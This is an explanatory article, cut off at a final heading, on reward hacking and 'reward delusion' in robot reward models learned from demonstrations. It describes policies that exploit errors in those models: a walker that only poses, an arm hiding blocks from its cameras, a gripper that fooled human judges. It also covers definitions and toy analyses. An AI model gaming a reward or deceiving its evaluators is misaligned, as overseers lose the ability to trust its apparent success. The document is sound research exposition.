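# Reward hacking and reward delusion in reward models learned from demonstrations for continuous control

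## How a reward is learned from demonstrations and then optimised

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high proxy reward but fails the task that the reward stands for. It occurs in fields such as robot learning, where an algorithm improves a robot's behaviour by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. For many physical tasks, nobody can write a formula that computes the reward from the robot's sensor readings. Engineers instead use examples of the task to train a neural network, called the reward model, to predict the reward, and the robot learns from these predictions.

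Those predictions can be badly wrong in situations that the examples did not include. If the reward model predicts a high reward for a state in which the robot has achieved nothing, an algorithm that maximises the prediction will tend to steer the robot into that state. Roboticists call such an error a reward delusion. *A Practical Approach to Insertion with Variable Socket Position* (Vecerik, Sushkov and colleagues, 2018) already used the term when discussing a network that detected from camera images whether a plug was in its socket. The reward model can also make the opposite error, predicting a low reward for good behaviour, which causes different problems.

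### A robot arm lifts an object

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) aims to solve two problems, one of which is reward delusions. One of its simulated tasks illustrates how a reward is learned and then optimised. A Kinova Jaco arm stands behind a tray holding three coloured blocks and a banana-shaped object, which the arm must grasp and lift.

Twenty times a second, the controller reads the *state*, which includes joint positions and velocities, forces at the wrist and the position of the grip. It then outputs an *action* made up of nine real numbers, one velocity for each of the six arm joints and three hand joints. Problems with real-valued actions like these are called continuous control problems, in contrast to games where a player picks from a short list of moves. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action. After 400 steps, or 20 seconds, the *episode*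 ends and the next one starts with the objects in new random positions.

At every step the simulator can compute a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on the distance between the hand and the banana and on the banana's height above the tray. The *return* is the sum of these rewards from some step $t$ onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t=\sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,r_i$$

Xu and Denil set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a reward one second in the future counts for about 82% of its undiscounted value, and one ten seconds away for about 13%. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with the highest expected return.

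### Actor and critic

The simplest method, estimating how good every available action is and taking the best, is impossible with real-valued actions. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, pointed out that even three settings per joint give a seven-joint arm 2,187 possible actions. The Jaco's nine joints would give 19,683, and three velocities per joint is far too coarse to grasp anything. Their algorithm, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), instead trains two networks. The *actor* $\mu(s)$ is the policy. The *critic* $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy from then on.

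Training runs in a loop. The robot acts on the actor's output plus some random noise, which makes it try things that the policy alone would not. Each step yields a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state, $(s,a,r,s')$, and the program puts that record into a *replay buffer*, a large store of past experience. The learner then draws a random batch from the buffer and computes a target for each record:

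$$y=r+\gamma\,Q'\big(s',\mu'(s')\big)$$

The target is the reward that the record contains plus the critic's own estimate of everything after it. $Q'$ and $\mu'$ are slow-moving copies of the two networks, which Lillicrap and colleagues introduced because training tends to diverge if the critic chases a target that shifts with every update. The learner adjusts the critic to reduce $(y-Q(s,a))^2$. Then it adjusts the actor. Since the critic is a differentiable function of the action, its gradient $\nabla_a Q(s,a)$ gives the direction in which a small change to the nine velocities would raise the estimated return fastest, and the learner shifts the actor's parameters $\theta$ so that its output moves that way:

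$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s)}\,\nabla_\theta\,\mu(s)\Big]$$

An algorithm of this kind is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from data from earlier versions of the policy or from a human steering the arm. This makes it attractive for robots, whose experience is slow and costly to gather.

Xu and Denil used D4PG, a descendant of DDPG introduced in *Distributed Distributional Deterministic Policy Gradients* (Barth-Maron, Hoffman and colleagues, 2018). D4PG's critic predicts a probability distribution over returns instead of DDPG's single average. Its training targets add up several recorded rewards (five in Xu and Denil's settings) and then use the critic's estimate for the rest of the return. Many copies of the actor fill one replay buffer in parallel. Newer systems for physical robots have the same basic structure. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic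 Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) also train a critic and an actor from replay, taking half of each batch from a buffer of human demonstrations and half from the robot's own experience.

The reward enters the algorithm only as the $r$ in the critic's target, and no later step checks it. Barth-Maron and colleagues stress that the actor's update depends only on the learned critic. So if $r$ is too high in some region of the state space, the critic learns to predict high returns for actions that lead there, and the actor follows the critic's gradient towards those actions.

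Critics also make errors that are separate from errors in the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) lists overestimated values among DDPG's known weaknesses. When the critic overestimates an action's value but the recorded rewards are right, new experience tends to lower the estimate, because the targets include rewards that are lower than the critic predicted. When the reward itself is wrong, the targets contain the same error, so new experience reinforces it.

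### What a reward model can learn from

In a simulator the reward for lifting costs nothing, since the program knows where the banana is. On a real robot someone would have to build a tracking system for it. Sometimes even the arm's joint sensors are no help: Vecerik and colleagues worked with a flexible plastic clip whose bending the joint encoders do not register. Hence the appeal of what Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, named reward modelling. One network learns *what* to achieve from human feedback, and a reinforcement learner works out *how*. The feedback can take many forms, including scores and preferences between pairs of trajectories. (A trajectory is the recording of an episode, step by step.)

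Researchers use the phrase "learned from demonstrations" for at least four kinds of data. For reward delusions, the most important difference between them is whether they include failures. Without examples of bad states, the training data provide no direct evidence of how low the reward in those states should be.

**Expert trajectories alone** carry no reward values, and the method assumes they contain no failures. Examples of bad behaviour must come from somewhere else, in practice from the learning robot's own attempts. The expert need not be a person. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained policies on the true cost functions of their tasks, then recorded those policies as the experts. Xu and Denil did much the same, using 50 expert trajectories for lifting and 200 for the harder task of stacking one block on another.

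**Trajectories with a numerical reward at each step** may or may not contain failures, depending on what produced them. For their experiments on reward delusions, Xu and Denil trained an expert policy on the true reward and collected trajectories from its checkpoints, which are copies saved at successive stages of training, from the first random movements to the finished expert. They labelled each step with the simulator's true reward, so humans provided neither the demonstrations nor the labels.

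The labels in those experiments were exact, so inconsistent annotators cannot explain a gross error in the reward model. The error must come from what the data covered or how the network generalised from it. The data included failures, but only those of a policy being trained on the true reward. A policy that maximises a faulty predicted reward may fail in ways that none of the checkpoints did.

**Images of success and failure** are the usual choice on physical robots. Each image is labelled 1 or 0, with no partial credit for a near miss. Vecerik and colleagues trained their plug detector on images from a few minutes of teleoperation, in which a person steers the arm by remote control. For the policy learner, they also recorded 20 to 30 successful trajectories and as many deliberate failures, such as a clip with only one of its two prongs inserted. The classifier in *HACTS* (2025), a teleoperation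 system, had 200 positive data points and around 1,000 negative ones. Such data always include failures, but a human operator has to think of them or come across them before the robot produces them.

People can grade every moment of an episode by drawing a **progress curve**. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) had annotators draw a curve between 0 and 1 under a video to show how far the task had advanced. Annotators agreed well on which of two moments in an episode was better but poorly on the overall scale, so the reward model learns mainly to reproduce the ranking. The dataset includes failures without anyone having to collect them deliberately, because about 15% of its human demonstrations end with the task undone. The annotators also graded episodes from earlier, unrelated tasks to cover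 more of the state space.

### From data to a reward

With numerical labels, training the reward model is ordinary regression. Let $\mathcal{D}_s=\{(s_i,r_i)\}$ be the annotated data, each state $s_i$ with its label $r_i$, and let $r_\phi$ be a network with parameters $\phi$. The supervised objective is

$$\min_\phi\;\sum_{(s_i,r_i)\in\mathcal{D}_s}\ell\big(r_\phi(s_i),\,r_i\big)$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures the gap between prediction and label. Xu and Denil used the squared error. Fifty lifting trajectories of 400 steps come to 20,000 labelled states, which sounds like a lot until one considers how many positions an arm and four loose objects can take up. The sum runs over the annotated states and no others. Two networks can agree on all 20,000 and disagree wildly about a state that is unlike any of them, and the objective has no preference between the two. The part of the state space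 that the annotated data do represent is the covered region (papers often call it the support).

In these experiments, the reward model received only 64-by-64-pixel images from two cameras in front of the arm, while the policy received joint readings and other low-dimensional quantities. Xu and Denil chose this split to isolate the effects of reward learning from those of policy learning. As a result, the policy can still control the hand precisely even when the cameras show little or nothing of it.

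With success and failure images the reward model is a classifier, and a threshold turns its output into a reward. *PAKT* (2026), a method that combines hand-guided teaching with reinforcement learning, gives a current example. For each of four assembly tasks a separate network computes a score $f_\psi(o_t)$ from the current wrist-camera images $o_t$, and the robot receives

$$r_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \operatorname{sigmoid}(f_\psi(o_t))>0.85\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

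where the sigmoid function squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. Vecerik and colleagues had used nearly the same rule eight years earlier, with a threshold of 0.88. High thresholds make false positives rarer. Luo and colleagues note that a policy which maximises a binary reward of this kind maximises its probability of success in each trajectory. Strictly, that holds only as far as the classifier is right. What the policy maximises is the probability that the classifier's output will cross the threshold.

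Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) needs only expert trajectories. It trains a discriminator, a classifier $D(s)$ with outputs between 0 and 1, to give high values to the expert's states and low values to the learner's. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this as the usual convention today, though the original paper used the opposite one. The policy trains on the reward $-\log(1-D(s))$, which grows as $D(s)$ approaches 1. The two training steps alternate, so the reward keeps changing along with the policy.

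### True reward and pseudo-reward

All these methods put a second quantity beside the one that anybody cares about. The *true reward* $r$ expresses the intended task. The *pseudo-reward* $r_\phi$ is the reward model's prediction, and the policy trains on that. *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* (2021) applies the word to rewards from a GAIL discriminator, and Xu and Denil apply it to supervised predictions as well. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected true return of a policy $\pi$, and $J_\phi(\pi)$ for its expected return in pseudo-reward. The difference is

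$$J_\phi(\pi)-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_\phi(s_t)-r(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

The expectation on the right is over the states that the policy visits, whereas the regression loss measured error over the states in the annotated data. A reward model can therefore have a tiny training error and still be very inaccurate for a particular policy. In a simulator, researchers can compute both returns and compare them. On a physical robot, they have only the pseudo-reward and the judgement of a person watching the arm.

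How long an error lasts depends on whether anyone corrects the reward model while the policy trains. A *frozen* reward model does not change after policy training begins. Xu and Denil froze the supervised model $r_\phi$ in their experiments. Vecerik and colleagues also froze their detector, partly for speed. With a fixed network, the program evaluates each new transition once and stores the reward, which saves a lot of time when the learner makes roughly 10,000 updates per transition. Freezing is still common practice. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *EvoHIL* that robot builders usually train a visual success classifier before online learning and then freeze it, so later human confirmations reveal some of its errors without correcting them.

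An *updated* reward model keeps learning. Leike and colleagues intended this from the start, with the user giving feedback while the agent trains. Cabi and colleagues retrain theirs on new annotations between policies, and GAIL updates its discriminator continually. Zhang and colleagues update a success classifier during training on the robot itself. They label a frame positive only if the human operator has confirmed success and provisionally label every other frame negative, so the classifier's own predictions never become positive labels.

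Even after the reward model is corrected, its old errors can still affect training. Zhang and colleagues leave the rewards already in the replay buffer unchanged, so the critic can still learn from a false success recorded by an early version of the classifier. Xu and Denil's algorithm recomputes the reward each time the learner draws a batch, so a change in the discriminator immediately applies to old experience.

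## What counts as a reward delusion

The early robotics papers use the term "reward delusion" without defining it. In 2018 Vecerik and colleagues noticed that their agents occasionally exploited false positives from the plug detector. They trained a second detector and gave the reward only when both agreed, which, they wrote, "prevented reward delusions and further reduced false-positives". This wording implies that a delusion is more than a false positive, presumably one that the agent has found and keeps returning to.

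A year later, Cabi and colleagues put the word in quotation marks. They write that policies often exploit "delusions", cases where the reward model gives a high reward to undesired behaviour, in the first rounds of the training cycle, when the annotations still cover too little of the state space. Here the delusion is a property of the reward model, and exploiting it is a separate event. But in the next sentence, annotators correct a delusion by grading episodes in which they have observed it, and a person watching an episode observes the robot's behaviour.

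Xu and Denil used the term reward delusion in three senses in their 2019 preprint. In the abstract, "these reward delusions" are high-reward behaviours unrelated to the task, which an agent reaches by exploiting errors in the reward model and which can be dangerous. Later, they refer to delusions "in the reward function", meaning errors in the model. In the results, two baseline methods "suffer from reward delusions", and the term describes the condition of a trained policy.

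The terminology in the 2020 conference version shifts partway towards describing the model's error. The preprint said that learning algorithms exploit "these errors", which Xu and Denil changed to "these delusions". They also changed a paragraph heading from "Visualize reward hacking" to "Reward delusions", but kept the old sentence in the abstract.

The three papers share authors. Vecerik and three of his co-authors also worked on Cabi's paper, as did Denil, and Xu did his work as an intern at DeepMind. Using the term loosely probably did no harm among colleagues who had all seen the same robots go wrong, but it matters when somebody claims to have eliminated reward delusions. Limiting how far the policy may stray can stop the bad behaviour without correcting the model's error, while a better model may have a smaller error that the policy exploits just as much.

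### Three conditions

A workable definition keeps a part of each sense. A reward delusion is a large overestimate of the true reward by the reward model, in states that a policy trained on that model can reach and comes to seek. To make this more exact, choose a threshold $\varepsilon$ that is large on the task's own scale, for instance half the difference in reward between failure and success, and collect the states where the model is too high by more than that:

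$$B=\{\,s : r_\phi(s)-r(s)>\varepsilon\,\}$$

A reward delusion exists if some policy can reach states in $B$ from the normal starting positions, and training on $r_\phi$ makes the policy spend more of its time in $B$ than training on the true reward would.

Everyone agrees that overestimation is a condition for reward delusion. Xu and Denil illustrated it in 2019 with a sketch that plots reward against the state space. The model's prediction fits the annotated states but is far above the true reward over a wide stretch with no annotations.

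The reachability requirement excludes errors that no policy can exploit. A researcher with access to the network could probably compute an image of coloured noise that gets the highest possible reward, but no arrangement of the arm, the blocks and the banana would produce that image.

The pursuit condition excludes errors that don't change how policies rank. For example, if the model's reward is 0.3 too high in every state and all episodes last 400 steps, it overestimates every policy's total reward by the same amount. The condition also excludes errors that a policy could reach but never finds during training. Whether a frozen reward model leads to a delusion can therefore depend on the random seed of the training run.

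States can meet all three conditions and still look ordinary in an image, for example when an arm neatly lifts the wrong object.

In a reward delusion, the error is in the reward model's output, which is wrong only relative to the true reward. Despite the word "delusion", the agent need not believe anything false. Xu and Denil's policies receive no camera images, so no image could mislead them. Even the critic may be exactly right when it predicts that the arm will collect a lot of pseudo-reward once the hand leaves the picture, because the arm then does collect it.

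### The walker, the dropped banana and the hidden blocks

Xu and Denil show three policies that they trained on a supervised reward model, alongside the model's predictions. They offer these as qualitative examples and do not report how often each behaviour occurred.

The walker is a two-legged body that moves only in a vertical plane. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the walker earns true reward for moving forwards and for keeping its upper body off the ground. The trained policy strikes the pose of a walking body and stands still, yet the reward model, which works from pixels, predicts a high reward. A body in mid-stride looks much the same whether it is moving or not, and in the recordings of half-trained and fully trained walkers that pose presumably usually came with forward motion. The overestimate is smaller than it sounds, because standing upright does earn the part of the true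 reward that depends on height, and the model is wrong only about the speed. Human labels might not have worked well here either, since Cabi and colleagues warn that their progress curves don't suit tasks where speed matters or cyclic tasks such as walking.

In the lifting task, the arm drops the banana and moves its hand out of the cameras' view. That should lower the reward, but the prediction stays high. For this task, the evidence goes beyond a few chosen frames, because Xu and Denil also measured the prediction error and found it strongly positive for the supervised model.

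In the stacking task, the arm should put the red block on the blue one. Instead, it positions itself so that none of the objects are visible to the cameras, and the predicted reward is again high.

All three cases meet the conditions of overestimation and reachability, since the simulator can supply the true reward and the robot did reach these states. The evidence for pursuit is more indirect. The policies ended up in these states after training on the model, and Xu and Denil describe them as exploiting the error, but they do not show how often a policy trained on the true reward would stop mid-stride or cover the blocks. It would probably do so rarely, since neither behavior earns true reward.

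The hidden blocks raise a harder problem. Is the arm exploiting a mistake in the model, or interfering with a sensor?

One can argue that the mistake is in the model, because the cameras accurately show an arm in front of a tray and the network gives that image a high reward. If the annotated data had included such images with their low true rewards, the same network could have learned to score them low. Xu and Denil take this view. They call the covered tray an out-of-distribution state, and their remedy changes how the program computes the reward without changing the cameras.

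The case for interference is that the true reward depends on the position of the red block relative to the blue one, and the policy has hidden that position by covering both blocks with the arm. Any network that sees only the image must then guess. An engineer who takes this view will want to add a camera where the arm can't block it.

The case counts as a reward delusion even if one also calls it interference. When a picture shows only the arm, the best guess is the average true reward over all the situations that produce such a picture. For a policy that covers the blocks without stacking them, that average is low, and the model predicts a much higher reward. The classification would be less clear if the obstructed picture looked exactly like a finished stack, because then even the best possible model would score it highly.

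### A gripper that fooled its human judges

The labels in the examples so far were exact, but in 2017 a simulated robot hand failed in a similar way because its labels were wrong. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people without special expertise to pick the better of two short trajectory segments. These comparisons covered less than 1% of what the agent did. A network, which DeepMind (2017) called the reward predictor, generalised from the people's choices to everything else, and the agent trained on its output. A simulated body learned to do a backflip this way from about 900 human judgements.

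According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a robot that was supposed to grasp items instead put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such anecdotes, that the human judges watched from a single viewpoint. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that the judges could estimate depth.

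The people who judged the clips held a false belief. The reward model may have reproduced their opinions faithfully, but it still overestimated the true reward, because the intended task was to grasp the object. The policy reached the overestimated states and stayed there. This meets the three conditions for a reward delusion, and its cause is in the labels. The cause determines which repair can work. In Xu and Denil's stacking task, labelled examples of the covered tray would have given the network the information it lacked, but more clips from the same angle, judged by the same people, would have trained the gripper's reward model to make the same mistake with greater confidence.

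OpenAI describes such policies as tricking the evaluators. Training can produce them without any aim to deceive, because hovering in front of an object is much easier to learn than grasping it. If the judges rate both equally, the policy will usually learn to hover first.

### Failures that are easy to confuse with it

Reward hacking is a wider category than reward delusion, and much of it involves no learned reward. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which Dharna and colleagues retell, an agent trained on the game's score learned to circle a lagoon indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored 20% more than human players on average. The program computed the score correctly, but the designers had chosen a poor measure of racing.

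The *delusion box*, a thought experiment that Ring and Orseau published in 2011, is the closest in name to reward delusion. The box sits between an agent and its environment and lets the agent rewrite its own observations, including those that determine its reward. An agent that maximises reward therefore has an incentive to use it. Researchers have built a toy version, a grid world in which an agent waters tomatoes. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes its central feature as a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato. True performance counts only the tomatoes that are actually watered. An agent in the bucket sees watered tomatoes everywhere, so even a reward model that had learned the task perfectly from such observations would give it the maximum score. The stacking arm's cameras,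 by contrast, show an arm, and a better reward model could learn to give that image a low score.

*Reward tampering* means changing the process that produces the reward. Everitt, Hutter and co-authors analysed it in 2021, including changes to the reward function and to the information it receives. The delusion box changes the information, and the arm in front of the blocks does too on the interference reading. The walker changes neither, because it stands in full view of a working camera and nobody has altered the network.

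In 2017, Everitt and other co-authors had written about a *corrupted reward channel*, which is any situation where the reward that reaches the agent differs from the true one, for example because of a sensor fault or a software bug. The term includes reward delusions, but also cases in which no reward model makes an error. Two of Opryshko and colleagues' tasks show how different those cases are from reward delusions.

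Both tasks modify standard simulated bodies. Ant is a four-legged body that earns reward for running forwards. When its contact forces with the ground exceed a total of 400 and its speed exceeds 3.5, it also receives ten times the contact force as a bonus. This adds at least 4,000 points per step, while running earns only a few. The rule imitates a legged robot's motion sensor that saturates under hard footfalls and reports too high a speed. HalfCheetah, a body that runs in a vertical plane, earns a bonus of one point per millimetre when its front tip dips below a height of −0.23 while its speed exceeds 6. This imitates a fault in an optical sensor that is too close to the ground. True performance excludes both bonuses.

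A policy that stamps its feet for the bonus is hacking its reward, but the bonus is part of the reward signal, so a network trained to predict that signal would be right to predict it. Opryshko and colleagues point out that a reward model that kept learning would fit the bonus. Greater accuracy would make this hacking worse, whereas it would correct a reward delusion.

They also tried the reverse, training a reward model on data from a policy that moved at random, which almost never triggers the bonus. They then froze the model while the actor and critic kept learning from its predictions. Because the training data contained almost no examples of the bonus, the model didn't learn to reward it, and on average these agents matched agents trained on the true reward in both Ant and HalfCheetah. In one of the ten Ant runs, however, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model. The predicted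 return rose far above anything achievable, and true performance collapsed. That run is a reward delusion in the strict sense, although the environment was built to study a different problem. Because only one run failed, the effect on the average was small and not statistically significant, which is a reason to look at individual runs as well as means.

An overestimate in the critic produces similar symptoms, since the policy heads for states that turn out to be worth little. Opryshko and colleagues give a bound that separates the two errors. They estimate a policy's return by adding up $n$ predicted rewards and then using the critic for everything afterwards. If $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error of the reward model and $\epsilon_Q$ the largest error of the critic, the estimate $\hat J$ satisfies

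$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\le\;\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R+\gamma^n\,\epsilon_Q$$

provided that the estimate uses the environment's true dynamics and enough trial runs. With the settings from their grid worlds, $\gamma=0.95$ and $n=30$, the reward model's error counts about 15.7 times and the critic's about 0.2 times. Looking further ahead makes the critic's share vanish and lets the reward model's share grow towards 20. A perfect critic therefore offers no protection against a reward delusion. In practice the two errors are entangled, because $\epsilon_Q$ measures the critic against the true reward, while the critic learns from the reward model.

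In *goal misgeneralisation*, the fault is in the policy. If the Jaco arm trains on the true reward, but the banana always happens to be the object in the tray nearest to the hand, the policy may learn to lift whatever is nearest. The arm would then lift a block when somebody rearranges the tray. The reward was correct throughout training and would give this behaviour a low score if it were still computed. In a reward delusion, by contrast, the policy's behaviour gets a high score from its reward model.

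### Two formal definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed what they describe as the first formal definition. It concerns two reward functions and a set of policies $\Pi$. In the case of a pseudo-reward and a true reward, the pair is *hackable* on $\Pi$ if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

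$$J_\phi(\pi)>J_\phi(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi)<J(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the pseudo-reward but lowers the true reward. If no two such policies exist, the pair of reward functions is *unhackable*, meaning that a policy change that raises the pseudo-reward never lowers the true reward.

Unhackability is almost impossible to achieve. Skalse and colleagues summarise the result by saying that over all stochastic policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. This summary omits the case where both rewards rank all policies in the same order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) includes that case when it restates the theorem. If the policy set $\Pi$ contains an open set (roughly, some policy together with all its small variations), then any unhackable pair of nontrivial rewards must be equivalent. A trivial reward gives every policy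 in the set the same return, and equivalent rewards rank the policies identically.

The reason lies in a simple property of returns. Let $\mu_\pi(s)$ be the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ visits state $s$. Then

$$J(\pi)=\sum_s \mu_\pi(s)\,r(s)$$

so the return is a linear function of the visit counts. One can picture each policy as a point in space and each reward as a direction in which returns increase. If two rewards point in different directions, there is always some step that goes uphill for one and downhill for the other. An open set leaves room to take that step.

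*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also corrects a second theorem by Skalse and colleagues. For any reward and any finite set of policies whose visit counts don't all lie on one line, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to that reward. An unhackable proxy can't reverse the true reward's ranking of any two policies, so it can differ only in its ties. For example, one policy for the Jaco arm might never touch the banana, another might lift it halfway and a third might lift it fully. A detector that gives reward only for full lifts scores the first two the same and is unhackable on this list. If the list also includes a policy that drops the banana and leaves the camera's view but still sets off the detector at every step, the true reward and the detector become a hackable pair. A neural network's policy can vary continuously, so the guarantee for finite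 lists is of little use in robotics.

Every reward delusion that does real harm makes its pair of rewards hackable in this sense. This includes the posing walker, provided that $\Pi$ also contains a clumsy walker with a lower pseudo-reward and a higher true reward. Nearly every other imperfection also makes the pair hackable, so the definition is a poor test for reward delusions because it excludes almost nothing. It covers underestimates as well as overestimates, includes the circling boat and the stamping Ant, and applies whether or not training would ever find the two policies that make the pair hackable.

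The definition is more informative when applied to a smaller set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to two, a policy that is optimal for the learned reward and a fixed reference policy. The learned and true rewards are then a hackable pair only if one of these policies is better on the learned reward and worse on the true one, which an experimenter with a simulator can check directly.

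In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) include the reference policy in their definition of reward hacking. They argue that Skalse and colleagues' definition requires too much of a proxy, and that a definition should also exclude rewards nobody would take for a proxy. For example, maximising the negative of the true reward does terrible damage, but it would be strange to call that hacking.

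Their starting point is a *base policy*, some ordinary way of behaving that the designer had in mind. A reward counts as a correlated proxy if, over the states and actions that the base policy visits, its correlation with the true reward is positive:

$$\operatorname{corr}_{(s,a)\sim\mu_{\text{base}}}\big(r_\phi(s,a),\,r(s,a)\big)>0$$

Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, $J(\pi)<J(\pi_{\text{base}})$. The proxy is hackable if this is true of an optimal policy for it. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same definition to derive a penalty for leaving the states that the base policy usually visits.

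They checked the definition in five environments. In a traffic simulation, the true reward was the negative of total commuting time, the proxy was average speed, and the base policy imitated human drivers. Cars optimised for the proxy blocked a motorway's on-ramps to keep the traffic already on it flowing freely, and the true return fell from about −2,300 to about −57,000. Only one of the five proxies was a learned reward model, which scored a language model's answers. A larger reward model stood in for the true reward, and its score fell from 16.4 to 9.2.

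This definition is well suited to reward delusions because it places no limit on how wrong the proxy may be in states that the base policy seldom or never visits. Earlier work on robust decision-making assumed a maximum error in every state, which rules out the worst delusions. Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that a learned reward will satisfy the correlation condition as long as it generalises well within the data it learned from. In Xu and Denil's experiments, the policies that produced the annotated data can serve as the base policy. The reward model fits the states those policies visited well, but it fails on a covered tray, which they presumably seldom produced.

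This threshold is a problem, however, because whether a delusion counts as reward hacking depends on the choice of base policy. A delusion that only stops a policy from improving is not reward hacking by this definition if the policy still does better than the base policy. For example, the walker that stands still in mid-stride does badly compared with the expert that supplied some of the data. But it probably does better than the random policy that training started from, because it earns true reward for keeping its upper body off the ground. Its delusion would therefore count if the expert were the base policy and probably would not if the random policy were, even though the behaviour and the error in the reward model are the same.

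Opryshko and colleagues apply the idea to single training updates. An update induces reward hacking if it raises the return under the reward the agent receives but lowers the return under the intended reward. This definition covers updates that make a policy lose real progress as it moves into a delusion, but not a policy that settles into a delusion early, before it has made any real progress.

All of these definitions compare total returns, so they cannot be used to identify which component was at fault. The stamping Ant and the arm in front of the blocks can produce the same pattern, with one return rising and the other falling. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing $r_\phi(s)$ with $r(s)$ at the states the policy visits, as in Xu and Denil's frame-by-frame plots.

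## How a policy finds and exploits errors in a learned reward

Nobody programs an arm to hide the blocks from its cameras. An ordinary learning algorithm arrives at that behaviour by maximising predicted reward, and five claims together explain how:

1. The labels cover only a fraction of the states that the robot can reach.
2. Outside that fraction, the reward model's predictions can be badly wrong.
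3. Some of the errors are upward, so the prediction exceeds the true reward.
4. The search for a better policy takes the robot into states with upward errors.
5. Going to those states earns more pseudo-reward than doing the task.

Xu and Denil motivate their method with a shorter version of this argument. Each claim is often true of robots, but none is true of every task, and the argument fails on any task where one of them is false.

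### A straight line and a dropped object

All five claims hold in a toy example. A gripper lifts an object, and the state $s$ is the gripper's height, from 0 at the tray to 10 at the limit of the arm's reach. The true reward is $s/4$ up to height 4. Above that, the object slips out and falls, so the true reward is 0. The reward model is a straight line fitted by least squares to labels that all come from heights between 0 and 4. The result is $r_\phi(s)=s/4$, which fits every label exactly. At height 10, the model predicts a reward of 2.5, but the true reward is 0.

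Suppose the gripper starts at the tray, moves up or down by at most one unit per step, and then receives the reward for its new height. Over 100 steps, without discounting, two behaviours compare as follows.

| Behaviour | Pseudo-return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Rise to height 4 and hold | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Rise to height 10 and hold | 238.75 | 2.5 |

A policy that maximises the pseudo-return rises to height 10 and loses 96 of the 98.5 points it could have earned. An algorithm that makes only small improvements can find this policy, because each upward move raises the prediction by 0.25, even past height 4, where the object falls.

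Clipping the predictions at 1 does not fix the problem, even though no state in this task is worth more than 1. A classifier's sigmoid has much the same effect as clipping. Both behaviours then get a pseudo-return of 98.5, and a little unsteadiness in the gripper makes the wrong one score higher. If the gripper spends equal time at its target height, one unit above it and one unit below it, a target of 4 earns an average prediction of 0.92, because the gripper sometimes dips to 3. A target of 7 earns a steady 1. Under the true reward, the best target is 3, which averages 0.75, and a target of 7 earns nothing.

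A bound therefore still allows an error at each step as large as the difference between failure and success, which leaves plenty to exploit. It does help when correct behaviour already earns the maximum at every step, because a policy that starts out correct then gains nothing by changing.

### What the labels rule out

The claim that labels cover only a fraction of the states is the most likely of the five claims to hold, because labels are expensive. Partial coverage doesn't cause errors by itself. The straight line is correct at every height between 0 and 4, even though nobody labels them all. Whether errors appear depends on how tightly the labelled states constrain the prediction at unlabelled ones.

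For linear models this has an exact measure. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) uses a coverage coefficient, which compares how far two models can differ on a new input with how far they differ on the data. Let $x(s)$ be the vector of features that a linear model multiplies by its weights, and let $\Sigma$ be the average of $x(s)\,x(s)^\top$ over the data. Two such models can differ at $s$ by at most

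$$\sqrt{x(s)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,x(s)}$$

times their root-mean-square difference on the data. A straight line has the features $x(s)=(1,s)$. If the labels are spread evenly from 0 to 4, with mean 2 and variance $4/3$, the expression under the root at height 10 is $1+8^2/(4/3)=49$, so the factor is 7. Two lines that differ by 0.01 on the labels differ by at most 0.07 at height 10. By this measure the labels cover height 10 fairly well, although none of them is anywhere near it.

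The prediction at height 10 is still wrong by 2.5, because the true reward is not a straight line. The coefficient only compares straight-line models with each other, so it doesn't limit the error when the true reward has a different shape. A deep network could represent the drop at height 4, but labels from heights 0 to 4 are equally consistent with any other continuation.

The argument can fail if the data include even one well-placed labelled failure. Suppose we add a label at height 6 with its true reward of 0, and the model connects the labelled points with straight segments and predicts 0 above 6. It then predicts 0.5 at height 5, where the true reward is 0. The model still overestimates the reward there, but it predicts 1 at height 4, so the policy that maximizes predicted reward holds the object at 4 and the reward delusion no longer occurs.

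A real arm has many ways out of the covered region, though, while the toy gripper has only one. Labelling a dropped object with the hand in view constrains the prediction very little once the hand is out of view. Xu and Denil's arm learned to leave the cameras' view even though the annotated data included failures. Labelled failures have to lie on the routes that the optimiser would take, and often the only way to find those routes is to run the optimiser.

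### Why the best-looking behaviour is overrated

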